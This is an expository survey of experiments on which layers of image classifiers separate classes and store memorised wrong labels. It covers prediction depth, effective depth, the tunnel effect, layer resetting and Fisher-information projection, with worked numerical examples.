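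Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, measured this with a statistic that has no weights to train. For two classes with n images each, they join all 2n representations by a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every point. If S is the number of links between images of different classes, the separation is

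H = 1 − S/n.

With 12 images per class, 11 such links give H = 0.08, which means the classes are thoroughly mixed, and a single link gives H = 0.92. In the example with ships and frogs, all three links at the first layer join a ship to a frog, so H = 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. After the stretch, only one link does, so H = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, the highest possible value for two images per class.

Waagen and colleagues computed H for all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with 1,000 images per class, in a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. For raw pixels, H ranged from about 0.06 for cats and dogs to 0.75 for ships and frogs. For random classes, it was close to zero. The table gives the range, over five networks, of the change in average H on training images between the untrained and the trained network.

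| Output of | Random labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | −0.009 to 0.004 | −0.012 to 0.029 |
| Second convolutional layer | −0.015 to 0.008 | 0.032 to 0.095 |
| Third convolutional layer | −0.020 to 0.010 | 0.117 to 0.184 |
| Fourth convolutional layer, after pooling | −0.016 to 0.009 | 0.125 to 0.207 |
| First fully connected layer | 0.233 to 0.246 | 0.237 to 0.279 |
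| Last fully connected layer | 0.989 to 1.002 | 0.610 to 0.718 |

With true labels, class separation improves clearly from the third convolutional layer onwards. With random labels, the classes stay completely mixed until the fully connected layers, which separate them completely. On held-out images with random labels, no layer increased H consistently. Waagen and colleagues conclude that the fully connected layers are responsible for memorisation.

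These results locate where images with the same random label become neighbours, which is a narrower claim. The ships and frogs had a negative H even though a line could separate them, so the convolutional layers could have prepared the random classes for the next layer without affecting the statistic. A flat profile can also have the opposite cause. On MNIST with true labels, the convolutional layers did not increase H either, because the digits were already well separated as pixels. Nor do fully connected layers always come first, since in a VGG16 with half its labels permuted the random classes became separable within the convolutional layers. (The true-label networks also stopped training when validation accuracy peaked, while the random-label networks continued for 200 epochs, so the two columns differ in more than the labels.)

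### Prediction depth, for one image at a time

Averages over a dataset can hide large differences between images, so Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, assign a depth to each image. They compare the image's representation with those of the training images at the input, after various layers and at the final output. At each of these points, they take the most common label among the 30 closest training images. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this label matches the network's final answer at every point onward. Misclassified images also have a prediction depth, because the labels are compared with the network's answer rather than the correct one.

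As a made-up example, a five-layer network has two photographs of ships in its training set. The first has the correct label, and the second has the random label "frog", which the network has memorised.

| Photograph | Pixels | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Output | Prediction depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "ship" | airplane | ship | ship | ship | ship | ship | 1 |
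| Labelled "frog" | airplane | ship | ship | ship | frog | frog | 4 |

The pixels of both photographs resemble those of airplane photographs because the backgrounds are blue. From layer 1, their neighbours are mostly ships. At layer 3, perhaps 22 of the second photograph's 30 neighbours are labelled "ship" and two are labelled "frog". By layer 4, 18 of its neighbours are labelled "frog".

If the second photograph had been left out of training, the network would probably have called it a ship, with a prediction depth of 1. Baldock and colleagues classify difficult images by comparing their prediction depths when they are held out of training and when they are included. A low depth when held out and a high depth when included indicate that an image looks like a member of another class, as mislabelled images do. If both depths are high, the image is ambiguous, for instance because it is unclear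 or shows a rare kind of object.

"Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty" measured prediction depth in ResNet18, VGG16 and an MLP on four datasets. In ResNet18, the average depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST, followed by Street View House Numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which matches most people's idea of how hard these tasks are. The network also tended to learn images with a low prediction depth early in training, and retrained networks tended to classify them consistently. The prediction depths of individual images correlated more strongly between ResNet18 and VGG16 than between VGG16 and the MLP.

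The evidence on memorisation comes from VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% random labels. In the early layers, the neighbours of mislabelled images mostly had the images' original class. In deeper layers, they mostly had the random label. The network as a whole also shifts from the original class to the random label during training. These results agree with the separability results for mislabelled classes, although the two methods define a class differently.

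A disagreement at a single late layer can greatly change an image's prediction depth. If the probe at layer 4 had called the correctly labelled ship an airplane, the ship's depth would have jumped from 1 to 5. Prediction depth evidently also depends on the training method. Baldock and colleagues trained a network on part of CIFAR-10 using a loss that stops rewarding a correct answer once its score is highest, and very small optimiser steps, each computed from all the images. The images clustered by class only in the last layers, and the earlier probes did little better than in an untrained network. With the usual loss and optimiser, clustering began much earlier. Because they changed the loss and the optimiser together, either could be the cause.

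Later layers can lose a class that an earlier layer had right. Baldock and colleagues took the 100 most extreme cases of images that were hard to classify when held out but easy to fit in training. The ResNet18 classified only 25% of them correctly, while a probe at layer 4 got 98% right. The later layers had moved most of these images from the right class to a wrong one. Using the layer 4 probe is not a general way to correct the network, because choosing the 100 images required their labels.

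### Neural collapse and effective depth

Late in training, the representations in a classifier's last hidden layer usually approach a simple arrangement called neural collapse. All training images of a class have nearly the same representation. The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles. With C classes, the cosine of each angle is −1/(C − 1), so for ten classes the angle is about 96°. The output layer's weights for each class point in the direction of that class's mean, and the network in effect assigns an image to the class with the nearest mean.

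Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, note that neural collapse also occurs in networks trained on random labels. Its presence in the last hidden layer therefore does not distinguish learning from memorising. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) suggests that collapse is so common because it minimises the regularised training loss in these two architectures.

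Galanti and colleagues instead define a network's effective depth as the first layer at which the nearest-mean rule misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the training images. If the rule's error at successive layers of a six-layer network is 60%, 35%, 12%, 3%, 0.8% and 0.1%, the effective depth is 5 for ε = 1% and 4 for ε = 5%.

In convolutional networks of different depths trained on CIFAR-10, the nearest-mean rule was almost perfect from the eighth hidden layer onwards whenever the network had at least eight. Adding layers did not move this point deeper, so the effective depth seems to depend more on the task and the type of network than on the number of layers.

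When some training labels are random, the network separates the classes at a deeper layer. In a ten-layer network with 400 channels, the sixth layer reached 98% nearest-mean accuracy with clean CIFAR-10 labels but not when 10% or 25% of the labels were random. Galanti and colleagues report this as an increase in effective depth from 5 to 6 (their count is one lower than the layer number). On MNIST, with 50 channels per layer, random labels on 2% of the images raised the effective depth from 5 to 10. The narrower layers may explain the larger increase, since a narrow network needs more layers to fit arbitrary labels. In both cases the network still fitted its training labels, and the last hidden layer still separated the classes.

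This directly supports the claim that deeper layers do more of the fitting when labels are random. But Galanti and colleagues tested at most 75% random labels on CIFAR-10 and 10% on MNIST, not fully random labels. The nearest-mean rule is also strict. In the example with ships and frogs, it failed at a layer where a linear boundary separated the classes perfectly, so a network may make random labels linearly readable several layers before the effective depth.

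Galanti and colleagues also use effective depth to bound the test error. They compare a trained network's effective depth with the depth needed to fit its training data together with a second set in which a share p of the labels is wrong. If the trained network's effective depth is smaller, it probably misclassifies no more than about a share p of new images. For ten-layer networks, the bound was 10% on MNIST, where the actual error was 0.75%, and 20% on Fashion-MNIST, where the actual error was 10%. These bounds are loose but meaningful. The best older bound they tried on MNIST was 3,948, which is meaningless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The argument assumes that mistakes are spread evenly across images and wrong classes. This holds only roughly, since Baldock and colleagues found that retrained networks repeatedly give some images the same wrong class.

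*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applied the same kind of layer profile to uncertainty estimation. A collapsed layer gives almost the same output for all images of a class, which makes it hard to estimate uncertainty from that layer. The method chooses the layer with the highest nearest-mean accuracy among those that have not collapsed. It treats class information and the loss of other detail as two separate profiles, which need not change at the same depth.

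### Layers that add little accuracy

If a probe on a middle layer classifies almost as well as the whole network, the remaining layers seem to add little to classification accuracy. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, call these layers the tunnel and the layers before them the extractor. The tunnel begins where a linear probe reaches 95%, or by a stricter definition 98%, of the network's final accuracy.

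| Network | Dataset | Layer at 95% | Layer at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

In VGG-19, more than half of the layers belong to the tunnel. Making an MLP deeper lengthened only its tunnel, while training on more classes shortened the tunnel. In ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, raising the accuracy threshold by three percentage points moves the start of the tunnel by nine layers. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary when accuracy improves slowly from layer to layer, as it does in a ResNet.

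The tunnel compresses the representation. Masarczyk and colleagues counted the directions in which its variance was at least a thousandth of the maximum. In the tunnels of the MLP and VGG-19, this count fell to about the number of classes. Images of the same class moved closer together, and the class means moved further apart. In VGG-19's deeper layers, the count collapsed within the first 75 training steps.

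The compression removes information that other tasks could use. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then trained probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100, the probes usually performed best on the last layer before the tunnel. In a VGG16, class information also appears before differences within a class disappear. The tunnel begins at the seventh layer on CIFAR-10, whereas on CIFAR-100, heads trained on random labels could still separate images of the same class until the last few convolutional layers.

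When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel of a trained VGG-19 to its starting weights, accuracy fell considerably, even though the tunnel's layers add almost no accuracy when measured with a probe. This is because the network's own output layer depends on the tunnel, which a probe bypasses. The task does not require the extra layers, since shorter VGG networks trained from scratch did about as well, provided they were no shorter than the original extractor. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) applies this idea by identifying and removing redundant final layers before training has finished.

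Masarczyk and colleagues also swapped tunnels between two stages of training. They trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the extractor and tunnel after each stage. With the first extractor, accuracy on the first five classes was 92.0% with the first tunnel and 92.5% with the second. With the second extractor, it was about 51% with either tunnel. They conclude that the tunnel compresses representations in the same way whatever the task. But the second tunnel started from the weights of the first, so the two may simply have remained similar.

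All of these networks used images of 32 × 32 pixels. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how general the effect is with 64 networks and 8,604 probes. They defined the tunnel by the loss of information useful for other datasets. If a probe on a new dataset reaches 80% accuracy at the best layer and 60% at the last hidden layer, the network retains 75% of its performance. Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80%, which counted as a strong tunnel, and four had practically no tunnel.

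Larger images, more classes and data augmentation all weakened the tunnel. Augmentation raised the average share retained from 64% to 78%. In a 17-layer VGG-style network, the tunnel began at layer 9 with 32 × 32-pixel images and at layer 13 with 224 × 224-pixel images. The ratio of parameters to training images, which Masarczyk and colleagues had considered the main cause, mattered less. Among widely used networks pre-trained on the full ImageNet dataset, only ResNet-50 had a tunnel.

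The two definitions can identify different layers even within one network. In the same VGG-style network with small images, performance on other datasets began to fall at layer 9, but accuracy on the original classes did not reach 95% of its final value until layer 14. Between these layers, the network was still making its original classes easier to distinguish while discarding information useful for other classes. "Tunnel" may therefore refer to different layers in different papers. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) reports that compression also depends on the temperature, a number that divides the class scores before they are converted to probabilities. Changing the temperature alters the layer profile even when the images and labels stay the same, as changing the loss did in the experiments of Baldock and colleagues.

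These tunnel experiments used true labels. Based on effective depth, random labels should shorten the tunnel because the classes become separable in later layers, but the transition might appear at a different layer when measured with a linear probe.

### Whether there is a single depth

These methods measure the depth at which the whole class becomes readable, but the class usually depends on many features, which can become available at different depths. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) traces 10,000 features through a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Each feature is a direction in the last hidden layer, found by a method that describes every image as a combination of a limited set of such directions.

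They define a feature's complexity by how early a linear probe can read it. Let I_ℓ be the usable information, in the sense of Xu and colleagues, that layer ℓ gives a linear probe about the feature's final value. Over n layers, the complexity is

K = 1 − (1/n) Σ I_ℓ.

If a feature has I = 0.9 at each of four layers, its complexity is 0.1. If the values are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8, its complexity is 0.75. The simplest features responded to colours such as those of sky and grass, to lines, and to watermarks. Some of the most complex responded to whiskers, insect legs and ears.

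A residual block outputs f_{ℓ+1} = f_ℓ + g_ℓ(f_ℓ), where f_ℓ is the input that the shortcut carries and g_ℓ(f_ℓ) is what the block computes from it. Fel and colleagues used CKA to compare both parts with the final values of the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features. For the simple features, the shortcut carried nearly all the information from about the third block onwards, and later blocks passed it along almost unchanged. For the complex features, both parts contributed gradually over the whole depth.

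The same addition shows why it is hard to assign the output to one depth. If one leaves aside the ReLU after each addition and the changes of grid size, the last representation is the first plus everything the blocks have added. Class scores are weighted sums of this representation, so each block adds its own amount to every score. Take the difference between the scores for "ship" and "airplane" in a network with three blocks, starting from zero:

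| Photograph of a ship | Block 1 adds | Block 2 adds | Block 3 adds | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ship | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5, 1.0, 2.0 |
| Ship against the sky | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0, −0.5, 1.5 |

The first photograph is classified as a ship from block 1 onwards, the second only after block 3. But all three blocks contribute to the first photograph's final score, and half of it comes from block 3, so the label can be correct before the network has finished computing the score.

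Fel and colleagues found that, by the end of training, the features that contributed most to the class scores tended to be simple. This tendency was absent after the first epoch. During training, the average complexity of all features rose and then levelled off, but that of the most important 1% declined, so the most useful features became available in earlier layers.

The complexity measure assumes that each layer makes a feature as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this is clearly false early in training, when some features are more complex than they need to be. CKA also measures only similarity, so a high value on the shortcut does not prove that the network uses the copy of the feature carried there. Fel and colleagues' evidence comes from a single network trained on true labels. A plain network such as VGG has no shortcuts, so every layer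 would have to reproduce a simple feature for it to reach the output. This may be one reason Masarczyk and colleagues found longer tunnels in VGGs than in ResNets.

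## Changing individual layers to find where memorisation is stored

Probes, neighbour statistics and manifold capacity describe what a layer outputs. To find out whether a network's memorised answers depend on a layer's weights, researchers have to change those weights and check which of those answers the network no longer gives.

A simple lookup network shows how the two approaches can identify different layers. Its first layer gives each training image its own unit, its second copies these units unchanged, and its third connects each unit to the image's random label. Images with the same random label are grouped together only in the third layer's output, and only the third layer's weights contain the labels. But randomising the weights of the first or second layer would destroy the memorised answers as completely as randomising those of the third, because the wrong units would then be active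 in the third layer's input.

Changing one layer at a time can also miss layers that matter. Suppose the network has memorised the label "frog" for a photograph of a ship. Two layers each add 1 to the photograph's "frog" score, and a total of 0.8 is enough for "frog" to win. Resetting either layer alone leaves the answer unchanged, but resetting both changes it to "ship".

### Resetting one layer of a trained network

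Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, reset a single layer of a trained network and measured the test error without further training. Re-initialisation returns the layer to the random weights it had before training, while re-randomisation draws new random weights from the same distribution. They call a layer critical if the reset ruins the network's accuracy, and ambient if the error hardly changes.

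In an MLP with three hidden layers trained on MNIST, re-randomising any layer (giving it new random weights) reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Re-initialising a layer (restoring its own starting weights) seriously reduced accuracy only for the first layer. The network therefore didn't need what a later layer had learned, but it did depend on that layer's starting weights, presumably because the other layers had adapted to them.

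VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 also had their critical layers near the input and their ambient ones near the output. In ResNets, the critical layers were spread over the network, often in the first block of a stage, where the grid shrinks and the shortcut no longer carries an exact copy of the block's input. Many other blocks could even be given new random weights with little loss of accuracy, because the shortcut carries their input past them. More blocks were critical on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, especially in small ResNets.

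The VGG result does not test the claim that most of the fitting to labels happens in deeper layers, though it seems to contradict it. The networks learned true labels, and Zhang, Bengio and Singer measured errors on test images. A network could lose every label it had memorised for its training images and still have the same test error.

Layers that are ambient when reset individually are often not ambient when reset together. When Zhang, Bengio and Singer reset all the residual blocks except the first of each stage, ResNet-18 still performed fairly well, but deeper ResNets did not. Resetting every other block did less harm. They also trained networks in which the same blocks kept their random starting weights, and networks without those blocks. The table gives test error in per cent.

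| Network and dataset | Fully trained | One block reset (average) | Blocks never trained | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

On CIFAR-10, the network hardly needs these blocks. On ImageNet, ResNet-152 does much better with untrained blocks than with none, so even random layers can contribute to the computation.

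*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) describes a similar dependence between layers when networks learn shortcuts, which are features that happen to correlate with the label in the training data. Interactions between layers mattered so much that the effect could not easily be split into a sum of contributions from single layers.

### How the critical layers change with the network and its training

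The result also depends on how much of the network one resets at a time. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, rewound each convolution of a ResNet-18 separately instead of a whole block. One convolution, in the first block of the second stage, was critical, while rewinding most of the others made little difference. Its singular values and the distance its weights had moved during training were much like those of a non-critical convolution. A profile of weight ranks, like the one Yunis measured, may therefore not show which layers a network needs.

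Chatterji and colleagues replaced the choice between critical and non-critical with a number. They moved a layer's weights part of the way back from their final values θ^F to their starting values θ⁰ and added random noise of standard deviation σ. If α is the fraction of the change that remains, the layer's criticality is the smallest value of

α² ‖θ^F − θ⁰‖² / σ²

for which the average training error stays below a chosen limit. Suppose the weights of two layers have each moved a distance of 10. If the first layer works with α = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, its criticality is 100. If the second needs α = 0.8 and tolerates only σ = 0.05, its criticality is 25,600.

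Criticality summed over all layers was higher in a ResNet-18 trained with 20% random labels than in one trained on true labels. The sum does not show which layers account for the difference.

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), criticality increased towards the output in networks trained on chest X-rays, the reverse of the VGG pattern. Criticality also depends on the training method. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024), Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues compared fifty ResNet-50 networks trained on the same ImageNet images. They replaced the weights of one layer at a time with new random values and measured how much the class probabilities changed. The first convolution and the output layer were critical in every network, but no layer was dispensable in all of them. One convolution in the third stage averaged 36% criticality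 but reached 95% in a network trained with a particular kind of data augmentation.

These networks were all trained on the same true labels. If two networks differ in both their labels and their training settings, a difference in their critical layers may be due to the training settings alone, not memorisation.

### Testing mislabelled images separately

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) directly measured how changing individual layers affects memorised answers. They gave 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, MNIST and Street View House Numbers (SVHN) a random wrong label, and trained a ResNet-9, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer for 50 epochs. A network that returns the assigned wrong label for one of these images must have memorised it.

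The first experiment, gradient accounting, split each layer's gradient into a part from the correctly labelled images and a part from the mislabelled ones. The two parts were about equally large, although there were nine times as many correctly labelled images. They also pointed in nearly opposite directions. In the ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, their cosine similarity was below −0.75 at every layer for most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels. The mislabelled images did not contribute an unusually large share of the last layer's gradient.

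Maini and colleagues take this as evidence that mislabelled images influence the whole network. But the total gradient was much smaller than either part, so the two parts had to be nearly equal and opposite. If the correctly labelled images contribute 5.0 to a weight's gradient and the total is 0.2, the mislabelled ones must contribute −4.8. The same balance would appear in any layer with a small total gradient, however much memorised information the layer holds.

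Layer rewinding is more informative. Until epoch 30, the networks returned the wrong labels for fewer than 20% of the mislabelled images. Yet returning the final layers of a fully trained network to their weights from before epoch 30 had little effect on its memorised answers, so the later changes to those layers were evidently not needed for memorisation. Rewinding other layers did more damage, though the layers that mattered most varied. In ResNet-50, they were the third group of layers on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. The layers that mattered for mislabelled images also tended to matter for correctly labelled ones, so rewinding them may damage the network's performance in general rather than memorisation specifically.

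To separate general damage from the loss of memorised information, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its starting weights and retrained it on correctly labelled images only, with all other weights frozen. For most layers of the ResNet-9, including the last few, accuracy on the mislabelled images returned to nearly 100%, although the retraining had not included them. The frozen layers depend on certain features from the layer between them, and once it supplies these again, the details that identify a mislabelled image pass through as well.

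A success of this kind shows that the other layers contain enough information to produce the memorised answers. The original layer may have held some of this information too, because two layers can hold the same information, as in the example of the ship with two additions to its "frog" score. A failure shows even less, since retraining may find different weights that work equally well on the correctly labelled images. On MNIST, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70% while layer 5 was retraining, then fell below 10%.

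Maini and colleagues nevertheless describe layers 4 and 5 as important for memorising mislabelled images. By their own reasoning, a failed retraining cannot show this, though some layers may still contribute more than others.

The result for the output layer may arise because an image of a ship memorised as "frog" already lies among the frogs by the last hidden layer. An output layer trained with only real frogs labelled "frog" will then also classify the ship as a frog. The ship's representation could still have moved among the frogs in the convolutional layers just before the output layer.

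### The fewest channels that change an answer

Maini and colleagues then searched for the smallest set of channels on which the network's answer for a single image depends. They used gradients to find the channel whose removal would raise the loss on that image most while keeping the average loss on other images low. They set that channel to zero and repeated the search until the network gave a different answer. To avoid exploiting small quirks of one input, they averaged the predictions over five noisy copies of the image.

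In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, it took an average of 5.1 channels to change the answer for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. For more than 90% of the mislabelled images, fewer than ten were enough. The removal also did less harm to other images, leaving accuracy about ten percentage points higher than after the same procedure for a correctly labelled image. The channels were scattered over many layers, with a similar distribution for both kinds of image. Maini and colleagues conclude that memorisation is confined to a few neurons dispersed across the network. (For convolutional layers, they use "neuron" to mean a whole channel.)

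However, changing an answer may require removing fewer channels than the network uses to store it. A ship memorised as "frog" still looks like a ship, so "ship" may be a close second, whereas a correctly labelled ship may have no close rival. Suppose the winning score leads by 1.9 for the mislabelled ship and by 5.9 for the correctly labelled one, and each removed channel reduces the lead by 0.4. The answers would then change after 5 and 15 removals, close to the measured averages, even if both depended on the same number of channels.

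The scattering across layers does not depend on this count. It shows that memorised answers rely on channels well before the output. But a channel can be necessary because it carries a detail of the image, as in the first layer of the lookup network, even if it holds no information about the label.

Maini and colleagues also showed that training can determine where memorisation happens. In example-tied dropout, some channels in every layer are always active, while each training image has a few additional channels that are active only when the network trains on that image. After training, they switched off all the additional channels. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after this change. Accuracy on mislabelled images is measured against their wrong labels.

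| Dataset | Correctly labelled training images | Mislabelled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 → 99.2 | 100 → 0.1 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.9 → 95.8 | 99.6 → 1.4 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

The network lost nearly all its memorised answers and did slightly better on new images. Most of the correctly labelled images it now got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset. The additional channels existed in every layer, so the experiment shows that memorisation can be confined to chosen channels, but doesn't show that this happens in an ordinary network.

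Unusual images are a second kind of memorised example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* defines memorisation by the Feldman–Zhang score, the drop in accuracy on an image when it is left out of training. If models predict an image's training label 95% of the time when trained with the image and 15% of the time when trained without it, the score is 0.80. Maini and colleagues used an approximation to this score to select unusual images from datasets without added label noise. They could retrain any single layer of a ResNet-9 on typical images alone and still reach 100% accuracy on the unusual ones at some point during retraining. They infer that memorisation of unusual images is even more dispersed. But an unusual ship shares some features with other ships, so retraining a layer on typical images can partly teach it to classify that ship correctly, whereas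 it cannot teach the layer to label a ship "frog".

### Why other experiments point to deeper layers

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, also changed layers but reached a different conclusion. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with label noise, froze the layers up to a chosen depth, and retrained the rest from scratch on correct labels. The resulting test accuracy measures how useful the frozen layers still are. It peaked earlier in the noisy training when they froze the network up to layer 17 than when they froze it only up to layer 9, and then fell more steeply.

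This finding was used to improve training. The early layers were trained for 25 epochs, then the last block was retrained for 7 and the output layer for 5, each time with the preceding layers frozen. With 50% label noise, test accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 70.8% when all layers stopped training at the same time.

The comparison between depths is slightly uneven because freezing up to layer 9 leaves half the network trainable, whereas freezing up to layer 17 leaves only the output layer. Training the later layers could therefore mask damage in the early ones. The experiment also measures how useful the frozen layers are for predicting the true classes, which does not necessarily show where the network stores the wrong labels.

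The studies in this dispute differ in several such ways:

| Study | Changed labels | Compared | Examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephenson and colleagues | 50%, CIFAR-100 | Classes | How separable representations are |
| Baldock and colleagues | 40%, CIFAR-10 | Single images | Nearest neighbours of representations |
| Bai and colleagues | Several kinds of noise, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on test images | Usefulness of representations for true classes |
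| Maini and colleagues | 10%, CIFAR-10 | Single images | Necessity of weights and channels |

The amount to memorise also differs greatly. Suppose a network can already predict every image's true class. With 10% wrong labels in CIFAR-10, it must still store which images are exceptions, at 0.47 bits per image, and which of nine wrong labels each exception has, at another 0.32 bits per image on average. That is about 39,000 bits for 50,000 images. With half the CIFAR-100 labels permuted, the same calculation gives about 214,000 bits, more than five times as much. An average class also has nine correctly labelled images for every wrong one in the first case, but only about one in the second. A network may handle scattered exceptions with a few scattered channels but need a more thorough regrouping when half of every class is wrong.

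Much of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish where a network groups mislabelled images together from where it stores what it has memorised about them. Measurements by Stephenson and Baldock show that images with the same wrong label come together in deeper layers. Maini and colleagues show that the network's answers for such images depend on channels in many layers. This would be expected if early channels detected an image's details and later channels used them to move it to another class.

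The rewinding experiments conflict more directly. Stephenson and colleagues restored test accuracy by rewinding late layers of VGG-16, whereas Maini and colleagues found that rewinding the final layers had little effect on memorised answers. The two studies differed in their networks, the amount of label noise and the images used to measure the effect. Repeating both measurements on one network at several noise levels would show which of these differences matters.

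*Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) supports an intermediate position for networks trained without labels. Memorisation tended to increase with depth but did not always peak in the last layer. Units that strongly memorised individual images occurred throughout the network, including the first layers. These networks memorise images rather than wrong labels, so the result is only indirect evidence about networks trained on random labels.

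### Keeping only the most sensitive directions of the weights

Removing a channel is crude because the same channel may contribute to both general and memorised answers. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues instead separated directions in the space of a layer's weights. They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 to 100% training accuracy. One network also had to memorise 500 extra images of Gaussian noise with random labels, and another had to memorise wrong labels on 10% of the photographs.

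The Fisher information matrix describes how sensitive the network's class probabilities are to small changes in the weights θ. Let s_c(x) be the gradient of ln p(c | x), the log-probability of class c for image x. Then

F = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_c p(c | x) s_c(x) s_c(x)ᵀ.

The formula uses the network's own probabilities, so F does not depend on the labels directly. Its eigenvectors u_i are directions in weight space, and a large eigenvalue means that a small step in that direction changes the output a lot. To project the weights onto the top k eigenvectors, one keeps only their components along these directions:

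θ_k = Σ_{i ≤ k} (u_i · θ) u_i.

Suppose a layer has two weights, θ = (3, 1), and F has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its eigenvalues are 9 for the direction (1, 1)/√2 and 1 for (1, −1)/√2. Projecting θ onto the top eigenvector gives θ₁ = (2, 2), which keeps the average of the two weights and discards their difference.

Memorised information should lie mainly in directions with small eigenvalues because F is an average over images. If a direction has a sensitivity of 1 for all 50,000 images, its average is 1. If it has a sensitivity of 100 for one image and 0 for the rest, its average is only 100/50,000 = 0.002.

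About 45 of the first layer's 432 directions, roughly a tenth, were enough for photographs but not for the noise images. In the last layer, where projection did not separate the two kinds of image, about 5% of the directions were enough for nearly full accuracy.

A further experiment suggests that the first-layer result reflects the unusual inputs more than their labels. Bernstein and colleagues removed the directions that mattered most for one image at a time. Removing the top nine for a single noise image lowered accuracy on all the noise images from 100% to 75.6%, but accuracy on the training photographs stayed at 100%. If those directions had recorded only that image's label, the other noise images should have been unaffected. The network evidently uses some of these directions to process noise images in general.

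### Separating wrong labels from true ones

The network trained with some photographs mislabelled avoids this problem, because its memorised images look like the rest. Its results depended on which images Bernstein and colleagues used to calculate F. When they used only correctly labelled images, projection reduced memorised answers more than general ones in both the first layer and the second-to-last convolutional layer. The network also began to give many mislabelled images their true class. When they used a sample of all training images, the difference between memorised and general answers remained in the first layer but was smaller in the deeper one.

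They then combined the layers' matrices into an approximation for the whole network. The separation was clear when they calculated F from correctly labelled images, but not when they included mislabelled ones. The method therefore separates memorised answers well only if the researchers already know which labels are correct. The approximation also leaves out interactions between weights in different layers, which could matter if memorised answers depend on several layers at once.

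For the first layer, Bernstein and colleagues also measured how much each image contributes to each eigenvalue. Photographs contributed most to the large eigenvalues and noise images to the small ones, but correctly labelled and mislabelled photographs contributed in about the same ratio across all the eigenvalues. So the first layer's less sensitive directions are not specific to mislabelled photographs, even though removing those directions affects their memorised answers more.

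A linear model helps explain how this can happen. Each example has r features that predict the true answer and d features that act like a barcode, differing between examples but unrelated to the answer. With n training examples, the barcode features still correlate with errors in the labels by chance, and the model uses them to fit those errors. Deleting the barcode weights after training lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

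V · d / (n − r − d − 1),

where V is the variance of the label errors. For n = 1,000 and r = 10, the reduction is 0.11V with 100 barcode features and 0.98V with 489. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which directions form the barcode. If a useful feature varies too little, its eigenvector mixes with those of the barcode, and removing the less sensitive directions removes useful information too.

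A layer may therefore hold memorised information even if changing it does not separate the two kinds of answer, because general and memorised information may share the same directions. Alternatively, the last layer may store nothing about a memorised image. If earlier layers have already placed a noise image labelled "frog" among the real frogs, the weights that recognise frogs will give it that label. The accuracy curves would rise together in either case. Conversely, the first-layer directions that memorised answers need may only carry details to later layers, as the first layer of the lookup network does.
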